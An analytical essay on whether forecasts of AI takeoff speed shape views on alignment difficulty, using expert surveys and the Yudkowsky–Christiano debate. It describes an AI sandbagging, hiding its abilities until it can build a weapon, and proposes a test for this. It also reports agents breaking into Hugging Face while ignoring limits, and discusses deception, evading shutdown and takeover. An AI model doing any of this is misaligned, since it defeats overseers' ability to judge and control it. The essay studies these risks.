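A sudden lead in a crowded field would count against Christiano. He explains AlphaGo's jump by saying that too few people were working on the problem to make the smaller advances in between, and he expects far fewer such jumps once AI attracts enormous investment, as it now does. If one company's next model gained two years of progress on Epoch's index in a single step, or made a comparable jump in programming, where every leading company competes, he could no longer give that explanation. A surprising jump on a new test that few developers had worked on would be weaker evidence.

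Forecasters could also test Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth measures. Before a company finishes training a model, they could predict its index score and which specific new tasks it will be able to do. If they usually got the score right but the tasks wrong, progress would be smooth in a way that gives safety researchers little help. If they got both right over several generations of models, the continuity Christiano describes would be real and useful to safety researchers.

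A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because an AI might be hiding its abilities. Alexander describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Observers would see disappointing progress and then a sudden jump, even though its real ability had grown smoothly. Researchers could test for this by briefly training a seemingly stalled model on tasks it had failed. If its scores rose far more than so little training could explain, the earlier scores had probably understated its ability.

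## How the field came to expect gradual progress, and what happened to pessimism

If people's views about alignment follow their views about takeoff, pessimism should have eased as AI safety researchers came to expect gradual progress. According to Collier, most of them now expect it, and many sound much less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky. But the people who expect gradual progress today may not be the ones who used to expect a jump.

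### Before and after the 2018 essays

Collier traces the original story, in which an intelligence explosion kills everyone, to mailing lists, white papers and blogs from about 2005 to 2008. Hanson rejected that story and also worried less about AI, so a newcomer choosing between him and Yudkowsky was choosing a view of takeoff and a view of the danger together.

Many experts weren't part of that argument. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, say they polled experts because some people feared superintelligence within a few decades while others ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. In their first results, published in 2014, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching a high level by about 2040 to 2050. At that time, an expert could be calm about AI without having any opinion on takeoff.

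In February 2018, Christiano and AI Impacts both published essays against expecting a sudden jump. Christiano argued that weaker AIs would transform the world first, and AI Impacts went through the usual arguments for a jump and found none convincing. Christiano observed at the time that much of the safety community disagreed with him and expected a fast takeoff.

The evidence that these essays changed minds is mostly anecdotal. One reader of Christiano's essay moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of his answer to the chimpanzee comparison. Another, who already knew Christiano's view, moved away from it because the essay's defence was weaker than expected. A later reviewer thought the essay had shifted many people's opinions significantly, but nobody polled its readers before and after.

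Christiano also made it easier to expect gradual progress and still be worried. One reader had previously associated a slow takeoff with a vague sense that ordinary institutions would cope. Another had thought that expecting one meant underestimating how powerful AI could become. Christiano described a takeoff that lasted only a few years and could still go badly, so people who had expected a sudden jump could adopt his view and stay almost as worried as before.

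A small survey hints that pessimism moderated in this period. In 2017 an employee of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, guessed that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations saw more than a 10 percent chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future's value. When the employee asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of 19 respondents (58 percent) did. The employee thought the field had probably changed but that the original guess may also have been wrong, and there is no survey figure from 2017 to check it against.

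By then, pessimists had more than one kind of disaster to worry about. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked safety and governance researchers in August 2020 to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Its organisers wrote that it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible. A researcher who stopped believing in a jump could therefore start worrying about a slow failure instead.

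The public debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano in late 2021 don't seem to have helped the gradualists. In Alexander's small reader survey, opinion moved towards Yudkowsky.

### The year after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could soon watch AI improve from one version to the next. In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds."

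Public alarm grew in the same year. In May 2023, AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and hoped a short statement would help. Some signatories may have been worried for years, so we can't tell from the statement how much concern grew, only that it became more public.

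### What OpenAI says it changed its mind about

OpenAI is the clearest example of an institution changing its view of takeoff. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company writes that it used to see the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) as a single discontinuous moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

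OpenAI draws opposite safety lessons from the two views. If AGI arrives in one moment, developers can only practise for it, by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers learn to make the next system safe by using the current one. The company therefore releases models step by step, which also gives society time to adapt, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety and people who expected continuity saw a chance to learn.

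When OpenAI changed its view of takeoff, it clearly also changed how it works on safety. Whether OpenAI changed its view of how hard alignment is remains much less clear. It doesn't write that alignment has turned out to be easier, and it warns against assuming "alignment by default", since lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but admits that nobody has proved this. It also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

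OpenAI had earlier combined gradualism with a fairly pessimistic view of alignment. In mid-2023, months after Altman praised slow takeoff, the company announced that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed new breakthroughs. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* quotes that announcement and criticizes the 2025 statement for leaving out the difficulty. The response, which represents only its author's views, also argues that being able to predict centuries of upheaval in a few years doesn't make that upheaval safe.

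The same author suspects that OpenAI adopted a gradualist view because it wanted to release products. The author argues that the company often does things its earlier views would have condemned, so it needs to have changed its mind about something. If the suspicion is right, any optimism about alignment could have the same origin. This is a guess about motives that the company's published statements can't confirm.

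Mowshowitz accepts that progress is exponential but disputes what OpenAI infers from it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he points out that precautions can stop working between one model and the next. He also warns that people who wait for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. For example, if a harm doubles every four months and a company takes a year to respond, the harm will be eight times as large by then.

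### What surveys have measured

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and its surveys are the best available record of what a large population of researchers thinks. The respondents' views on takeoff hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent in all three surveys also gave a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within those two years.

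Their estimates of the danger didn't fall either, at least on the most direct question. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
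| Average chance | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can go from 5 to 10 percent even if only a few respondents change their answers. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2024, 51 percent did, with all wordings combined.

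Answers to one survey question did become more optimistic as language models spread. AI Impacts asked in 2022 and 2023 how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity overall, and the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. Views on takeoff stayed the same between the two surveys, so they can't explain the fall.

These surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because the respondents differ from one survey to the next. Only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied, and employees of the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The questions also concern how fast AI would pass human ability, not whether it would do so in a jump. Answers depend heavily on wording, too. The 2024 respondents gave a date 56 years later for when AI could automate every occupation than for when it could automate every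 task.

Specialists in AI risk are the most likely to have followed the takeoff debate, but only scattered figures exist on how pessimistic they are. In the 2021 survey, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median 30 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The questions and the people were different, so the small drop means little. But the second figure would probably be much lower if pessimism among specialists had collapsed.

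Those in the 2026 group who expected AGI sooner also gave slightly higher risks (the correlation was −0.25, which would account for about 6 percent of the variation). This correlation concerns when AGI arrives, not how quickly AI improves afterwards. Neither survey included a question about takeoff for the specialists, so neither can show that the two beliefs moved together.

### Other explanations for the moderation

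The field's average opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers put the risk at 60 percent on average, and 900 newcomers join whose average is 10 percent. The field's average falls to 15 percent. Collier's history supports this explanation, since she describes a large number of people entering AI safety after 2008, many of whom disagreed with MIRI from the start. MIRI's staff also gave much higher risks than other respondents in 2021, so an average depends heavily on who is in the sample. A critic of the 2026 meeting raised this problem, guessing that its guests represented only about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety.

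AI systems also turned out to be better behaved than some people had feared. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes an explanation from Leike, then at OpenAI. He wrote that a few years earlier, developers had seemed likely to reach AGI by training agents from scratch in games, and those agents would have known little about human values. Language models already know a lot about what people want, and they don't start out pursuing goals of their own. This is a reason for optimism at any takeoff speed. Collier similarly notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025 and very rarely showed the hostility of Microsoft's Sydney.

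If people became calmer because AIs behaved well, they should worry again when AIs behave badly, and something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says the pessimists appeared to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other companies reported similar incidents. This is a journalist's impression, but it fits the behaviour explanation well, because people learned more from the incidents about what AIs would do than about how smoothly they were improving.

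Working for an AI company might also make people more optimistic, or at least more careful about what they say, but it doesn't always do so. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more and calls that absurdly high. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gave a similar figure for the next ten years alone.

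The twelve aren't a fair sample, because the interviewers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, found people through their own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Companies may therefore keep safety researchers who think the problem can be solved and lose those who don't. Their staff would then look more optimistic even if nobody had changed their mind.

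Some of the moderation may also have come from politeness. One respondent to the August 2020 survey later admitted feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities because they might make the field look a bit weird. The same person had twice noticed giving unusually low estimates to people who might be put off by high ones. If others did the same, the field was more worried than it looked, and some of the alarm since then comes from people speaking more freely.

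### Gradualists who stayed worried

Christiano's views are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that gradualism leads to optimism. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This warning is consistent with his earlier view that a takeoff could be fast without being a jump. It is unclear from the warning whether he now thinks alignment is harder or only that there is less time to do it.

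Some people who take gradual progress seriously do not find it very reassuring. Shlegeris worked out in 2022 how a slow takeoff should change alignment research, and in 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Kokotajlo, whose AI 2027 scenario extends existing trends, told Palisade that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

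Yudkowsky remained pessimistic through a different change, in how developers build AIs. Collier points out that Yudkowsky concluded in 2006 that AIs would end up with alien values, even though he assumed that programmers would write those values by hand. He and Soares now reach the same conclusion about AIs that developers train, partly because training is so hard to understand. A view that stays the same despite such a large change in technology might be very robust, as Yudkowsky believes, or insensitive to evidence, as Collier suspects. Either way, a forecast of more gradual AI progress is unlikely to change it.

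### When a faster takeoff came back

By 2026 some people inside AI companies expected progress to speed up sharply. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case most plainly in *An Alien Mind*. He strongly expects that the recent pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He predicts capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years, though these may not break the trend, because he attributes most progress to steadily growing computing power.

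Pachocki is also worried about alignment. He believes no company has solved it, or learned to monitor AIs, well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In 2025, OpenAI emphasised learning by releasing models, whereas Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI seems to have become more cautious as its forecast changed, which is what we would expect if fear of a faster takeoff makes alignment look harder.

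But most of his reasons don't depend on speed. He thinks AIs may fail to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of when this will happen. The attack on Hugging Face gave him an example, since the agents avoided manipulating people but ignored other limits. OpenAI is also becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning.

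Speed matters to Pachocki mainly because alignment has to keep up. He reports meaningful progress on alignment but fears it may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. He doesn't write that he used to find alignment easier, so his essay isn't evidence that a new forecast changed his mind.

Researchers outside the companies have also become warier. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs, weapons or cyberattacks. To find out whether beliefs about takeoff and alignment change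 together, someone would have to ask the same researchers about both for several years, ideally starting before the next incident.

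## Which belief drives which

Suppose Anna expects AI to improve in a sudden jump and thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, while Ben expects small steps and thinks alignment is manageable. These combinations are typical, but Anna and Ben could have arrived at them in at least four ways.

Anna may have started with a belief about takeoff. She expects a jump in AI capabilities, infers that developers will get no useful practice, and concludes that alignment will be hard. Most published arguments also go from takeoff speed to alignment difficulty.

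She could also have reasoned from the difficulty of alignment to the speed of takeoff. If AIs are hard to align, companies may not trust the weaker ones with important work, so those AIs will have little effect before a much stronger one arrives. A badly aligned AI might also hide its abilities until it could win. Either would make the takeoff look more sudden.

Alternatively, beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty may both come from a deeper one, such as a view of what intelligence is. They would then be correlated without either causing the other, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age.

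Finally, Anna may be gloomy by temperament, or have friends who hold both beliefs.

These explanations predict different reactions to new evidence:

| What drives the beliefs | After strong evidence of a slow, gradual takeoff | After strong evidence that training controls an AI's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff beliefs drive difficulty beliefs | Anna becomes more hopeful about alignment | Her takeoff forecast stays the same |
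| Difficulty beliefs drive takeoff beliefs | She stays pessimistic about alignment | She expects a slower takeoff |
| A deeper belief drives both | Both beliefs change if the evidence undermines the deeper one | The same |
| Temperament or social group drives both | Little changes unless her friends change their minds | The same |

Real people probably fit more than one row.

### Deeper beliefs that could produce both

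The best-known candidate is the belief that intelligence has a simple core. If it does, many abilities should arrive together, which makes a jump more likely and removes some warnings. *There is no IQ for AI* compares an AI that finds a few software flaws that criminals exploit with one that hacks everything on the internet, hides what it is doing and takes over the world. If these skills are separate, the crimes should come first and alert people. The more closely an AI's skills rise together, the less likely people are to see one dangerous skill by itself.

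Yudkowsky bases this belief on human evolution, and his forecast of takeoff seems to come from it. He argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the economy could double over four years first only if AI developers missed the core for years while finding shallower methods valuable enough to transform the economy. His pessimism about alignment doesn't depend on that forecast, though. He expects that even if developers notice an AI starting to avoid detection, stop, and try to align it, they will fail and somebody else will go ahead anyway. Evidence of a slower takeoff would therefore do little to reassure him, which fits better with one belief driving both views than with his takeoff forecast driving his pessimism.

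The belief that training makes AIs pursue goals coherently may also drive views on both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Such an AI would have reasons to improve itself, which could speed up takeoff, and to resist correction, which would make it hard to align. Someone who expects AIs to remain collections of habits will expect people to direct the improvements and a fault in one habit not to affect the others. The belief in coherent goals probably affects views on difficulty more than views on takeoff, since researchers could speed up their work enormously by using an AI with no goals of its own.

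People also differ in how far they trust trends over theory. Christiano observes that technologies usually improve steadily, and wants a good reason to expect an exception. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He thinks smooth progress is a specific claim about how research turns into ability, and needs as much support as any other claim.

An online discussion of takeoff speeds shows how trust in trends can affect beliefs about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. One participant imagined a company called OpenSoft with a new model the size of a human brain. The model would be very profitable but still make silly mistakes. In this scenario, MIRI warns that the model may already be deceiving its developers and may be able to take over the world. OpenSoft's staff answer that sudden jumps in capability are unlikely and that nobody has yet seen enormous profits or warning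 shots from AI, so they release the model.

The other participant thought a company might well decide this way, and would probably make similar arguments themselves. They would start from how much general ability earlier tenfold increases in size had added, not from a belief in slow takeoff, and conclude that another tenfold increase was extremely unlikely to produce an AI that could take over. They would not use this argument to rule out deception, and they would also consider whatever specific evidence MIRI had.

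That restriction is important because the staff can learn very little about a model's aims from a trend in its abilities. A third participant thought MIRI was too quick to suspect deception, because Yudkowsky had once thought GPT-3 might be pretending to be bad at balancing brackets, which later looked unlikely. Someone who has seen several such alarms turn out to be false will trust the next one less, and may become calmer about both takeoff and alignment.

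### A general factor of doom

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected a simpler cause. In a survey of climate experts, those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. This surprised Heninger, who would have expected them to be more interested in studying other options. He guessed that experts first decide how bad climate change will be, then answer every other question to match.

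He proposed testing this with questions with no obvious connection, such as how much one degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If gloomy answers were still correlated, a general factor of doom would be a good explanation.

Heninger listed nine questions about AI, on topics including takeoff, the difficulty of teaching an AI values, and the difficulty of enforcing rules on AI research. If each had only a gloomy and a hopeful answer, there would be 512 possible combinations (2⁹), and it would be odd if most people gave all gloomy or all hopeful answers. He had the impression that many people's answers do go together, but admitted that he had no good evidence.

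He cited the pandemic as an example of a mixed result. He had been too pessimistic about vaccines, since designing a good one took only two days, and too optimistic about public health agencies.

In a comment on *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Kokotajlo wrote that some of these answers should be strongly correlated. A faster takeoff leaves less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so anyone who expects one has a reason to expect a worse outcome.

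Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, suggested that one cluster of views produces many of the pessimistic answers. The central view is that researchers who continue on their present course will develop general AI by default, with little warning. Someone who believes this has reason, whatever their temperament, to expect AI soon, a fast takeoff, difficult alignment, disaster if the first attempt fails, and poor coordination among the people who would have to respond.

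Korzekwa found other pessimistic answers harder to explain this way. Many pessimists also think that warning shots will not improve anyone's behaviour. But a person could expect takeoff to be too fast for governments to handle and still think governments would respond sensibly if they had ten years. A belief that everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, would explain some of these answers. Kokotajlo agreed that these answers should be only mildly correlated with views on takeoff, and that somebody should measure whether the real correlation is stronger.

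A commenter called leogao answered all nine questions and said the answers went together because of an underlying model. The commenter mostly assumed a fast takeoff and put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if nobody solves alignment, but didn't think it would be hard to teach an AI values, and thought it relatively easy to design good rules for AI research, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce them. This mix looks more like the result of a model than of general pessimism, though one person's answers can't settle the matter.

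Other commenters explained the climate survey differently. Experts who want to cut emissions may see geoengineering as a rival to their preferred solution and judge it more harshly. Similarly, people who hope a small group of researchers will solve alignment may be too pessimistic about regulation. Some critics suspect a habit of treating any nonzero force as overwhelming. People with this habit would expect a fast takeoff because they think every feedback loop will explode, and a failed response because they think every imperfect rule is useless.

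### Exchanging one belief

Anna and Ben could find out how much of their disagreement comes from takeoff speed by stating conditional estimates of the risk of catastrophe, one for a fast takeoff and one for a slow takeoff. Suppose Anna thinks a fast takeoff is 80 percent likely. She puts the risk at 90 percent if takeoff is fast and 70 percent if it is slow, so her overall estimate is 86 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70). Ben thinks a fast takeoff is 20 percent likely, and he puts the risk at 40 percent if takeoff is fast and 10 percent if it is slow. His overall estimate is 16 percent.

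Now change only their takeoff forecasts:

| | Anna's risk | Ben's risk | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 86% | 16% | 70 |
| They exchange takeoff forecasts | 74% | 34% | 40 |
| Both give a fast takeoff 80% | 86% | 34% | 52 |
| Both give a fast takeoff 20% | 74% | 16% | 58 |

Most of the gap remains after Anna and Ben exchange takeoff forecasts. The exchange makes takeoff look more important than it is, because they still disagree about it, with their positions reversed. If they agreed about takeoff, 52 to 58 points would remain, which is at least about three-quarters of the gap. Anna thinks even a slow takeoff is more dangerous than Ben thinks a fast one is.

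Another two people might both put the risk at 90 percent for a fast takeoff and 10 percent for a slow one. If one gave a fast takeoff an 80 percent chance and the other gave it 20 percent, their overall risk estimates would be 74 and 26 percent, and the whole gap would disappear once they agreed on takeoff. If instead each person's risk estimate were the same for both kinds of takeoff, agreeing on takeoff would leave the gap unchanged. People's actual conditional estimates would show where they fall between these extremes.

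They wouldn't show where the beliefs came from. Anna's view of intelligence could explain both her 80 percent chance of a fast takeoff and her 70 percent risk from a slow one. If she gave up her takeoff forecast because she no longer believed that intelligence has a simple core, the 70 percent would probably fall too. The calculation would then understate how much her overall estimate changed.

"Simulating the *rest* of the political disagreement" describes its author's mistake of imagining that other people differed on one belief and shared all the rest. The author was at least 60 percent confident that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of six years or more, and argued that people who put the probability at only 15 percent should want a pause too. But someone who really believes 15 percent may worry mainly about other dangers and prefer other remedies.

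### What worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed about

The most detailed real estimates come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others.

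For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and talked in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups were estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, which is a different question from how hard alignment is.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not why they still disagreed.

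Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't.

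The crux that would bring the two sides closest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. Most of the narrowing would come from worried participants becoming less worried if evaluators didn't find these abilities.

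No question asked directly whether AI would improve in a jump, but three came close. These are the median answers from each group:

| Event | Chance of the event: worried / sceptical | Worried group's risk: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computing power needed for a leading result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
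| An AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself, by 2030 | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| The economy grows by more than 15 percent in a year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

If the 100-fold fall happened and everybody knew it, the worried group would put the risk about a hundred times higher than the sceptics would. If the worried group merely adopted the sceptics' forecast of that event, their own estimate would go from about 24 to 23 percent. With the economic question, where the forecasts differ most, it would go from about 22 to 20 percent. (These are rough figures, because the medians in a row can come from different people.)

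Rosenberg and colleagues' own measure gives similar results. Learning whether the 100-fold fall or the self-made AI software had come about would reduce a typical pair's disagreement by about 1.5 percent on average. Learning about economic growth would increase the disagreement by about 5 percent, because the worried participants would change their estimates and the sceptics would hardly change theirs.

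These results count against the idea that forecasts of takeoff explain most of the gap between the two groups. They are weaker evidence about the dispute between people like Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both take the danger seriously, because a sceptic who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance holds a very different view from an alignment researcher who expects gradual progress.

A comparison within the worried group would be more relevant, since its members' final estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent. The institute has published every participant's conditional forecasts in a data archive, *adversarial-collab*, so anyone can check whether those who expected faster progress also saw more risk. With only 11 people, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely to occur by chance.

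Takeoff speed could explain more of the disagreement in the two groups' long-range forecasts. Each group gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics evidently expect very capable AI to exist for centuries before it displaces humans in this way, which sounds like an extremely slow takeoff.

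When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including widespread misery or the loss of half the population, the groups' estimates were close, at 40 percent for the worried and 30 percent for the sceptics. Their large disagreement about 2100 may therefore be mostly about timing, although the broader set of outcomes probably explains some of the agreement.

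The sceptics' late date is also hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves to further research why they expect such a long interval. A reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well. Participants who answered this differently could give different dates even if they expected the same progress in AI.

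### Worldviews and trusted peers

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and often began by observing that more intelligent species, such as humans, have driven many others to extinction. This difference is close to the disagreement over trends and theory, and could easily affect a person's views on both takeoff and alignment.

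Some evidence also suggests that social groups influence these beliefs. For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the typical worried participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the typical sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters became worried.

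People may adopt their friends' views because they trust their friends' knowledge, rather than to conform. If a friend who knows a lot about engines stops driving a certain car, you might sensibly stop too, because she has probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier reason than conformity. Beliefs would still cluster by group, since people would learn about takeoff and alignment from the same friends.

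The evidence on temperament is much thinner. The sceptics answered more emails and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait.

### The correlation that surveys could measure

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about both very rapid progress after human-level AI and extinction, so the answers could show whether the two beliefs go together. It isn't clear whether anyone has published that correlation. The correlation can't be worked out from the medians AI Impacts reports, because a group could have the same two medians whether the people who expect rapid progress are the most or least worried about extinction.

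Heninger compared the answers to three pairs of questions in the 2022 survey and saw no obvious relationship. But every pair included the question of how soon AI would arrive, and none compared answers about takeoff with answers about extinction. The respondents were machine learning researchers, most of whom may never have thought about how the questions fit together. Heninger couldn't tell whether they had detailed models of the future or no model at all.

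Even a strong correlation would leave all four explanations open, so a useful survey would cover more than the two beliefs. It could include a question about whether intelligence has a simple core, and some unrelated questions, such as Heninger's about the monsoon. If beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty were not correlated among people with the same view of intelligence, a deeper belief would be the likely cause of the overall correlation. If the people who expected a fast takeoff also expected the weakest monsoon, temperament would look much more likely.
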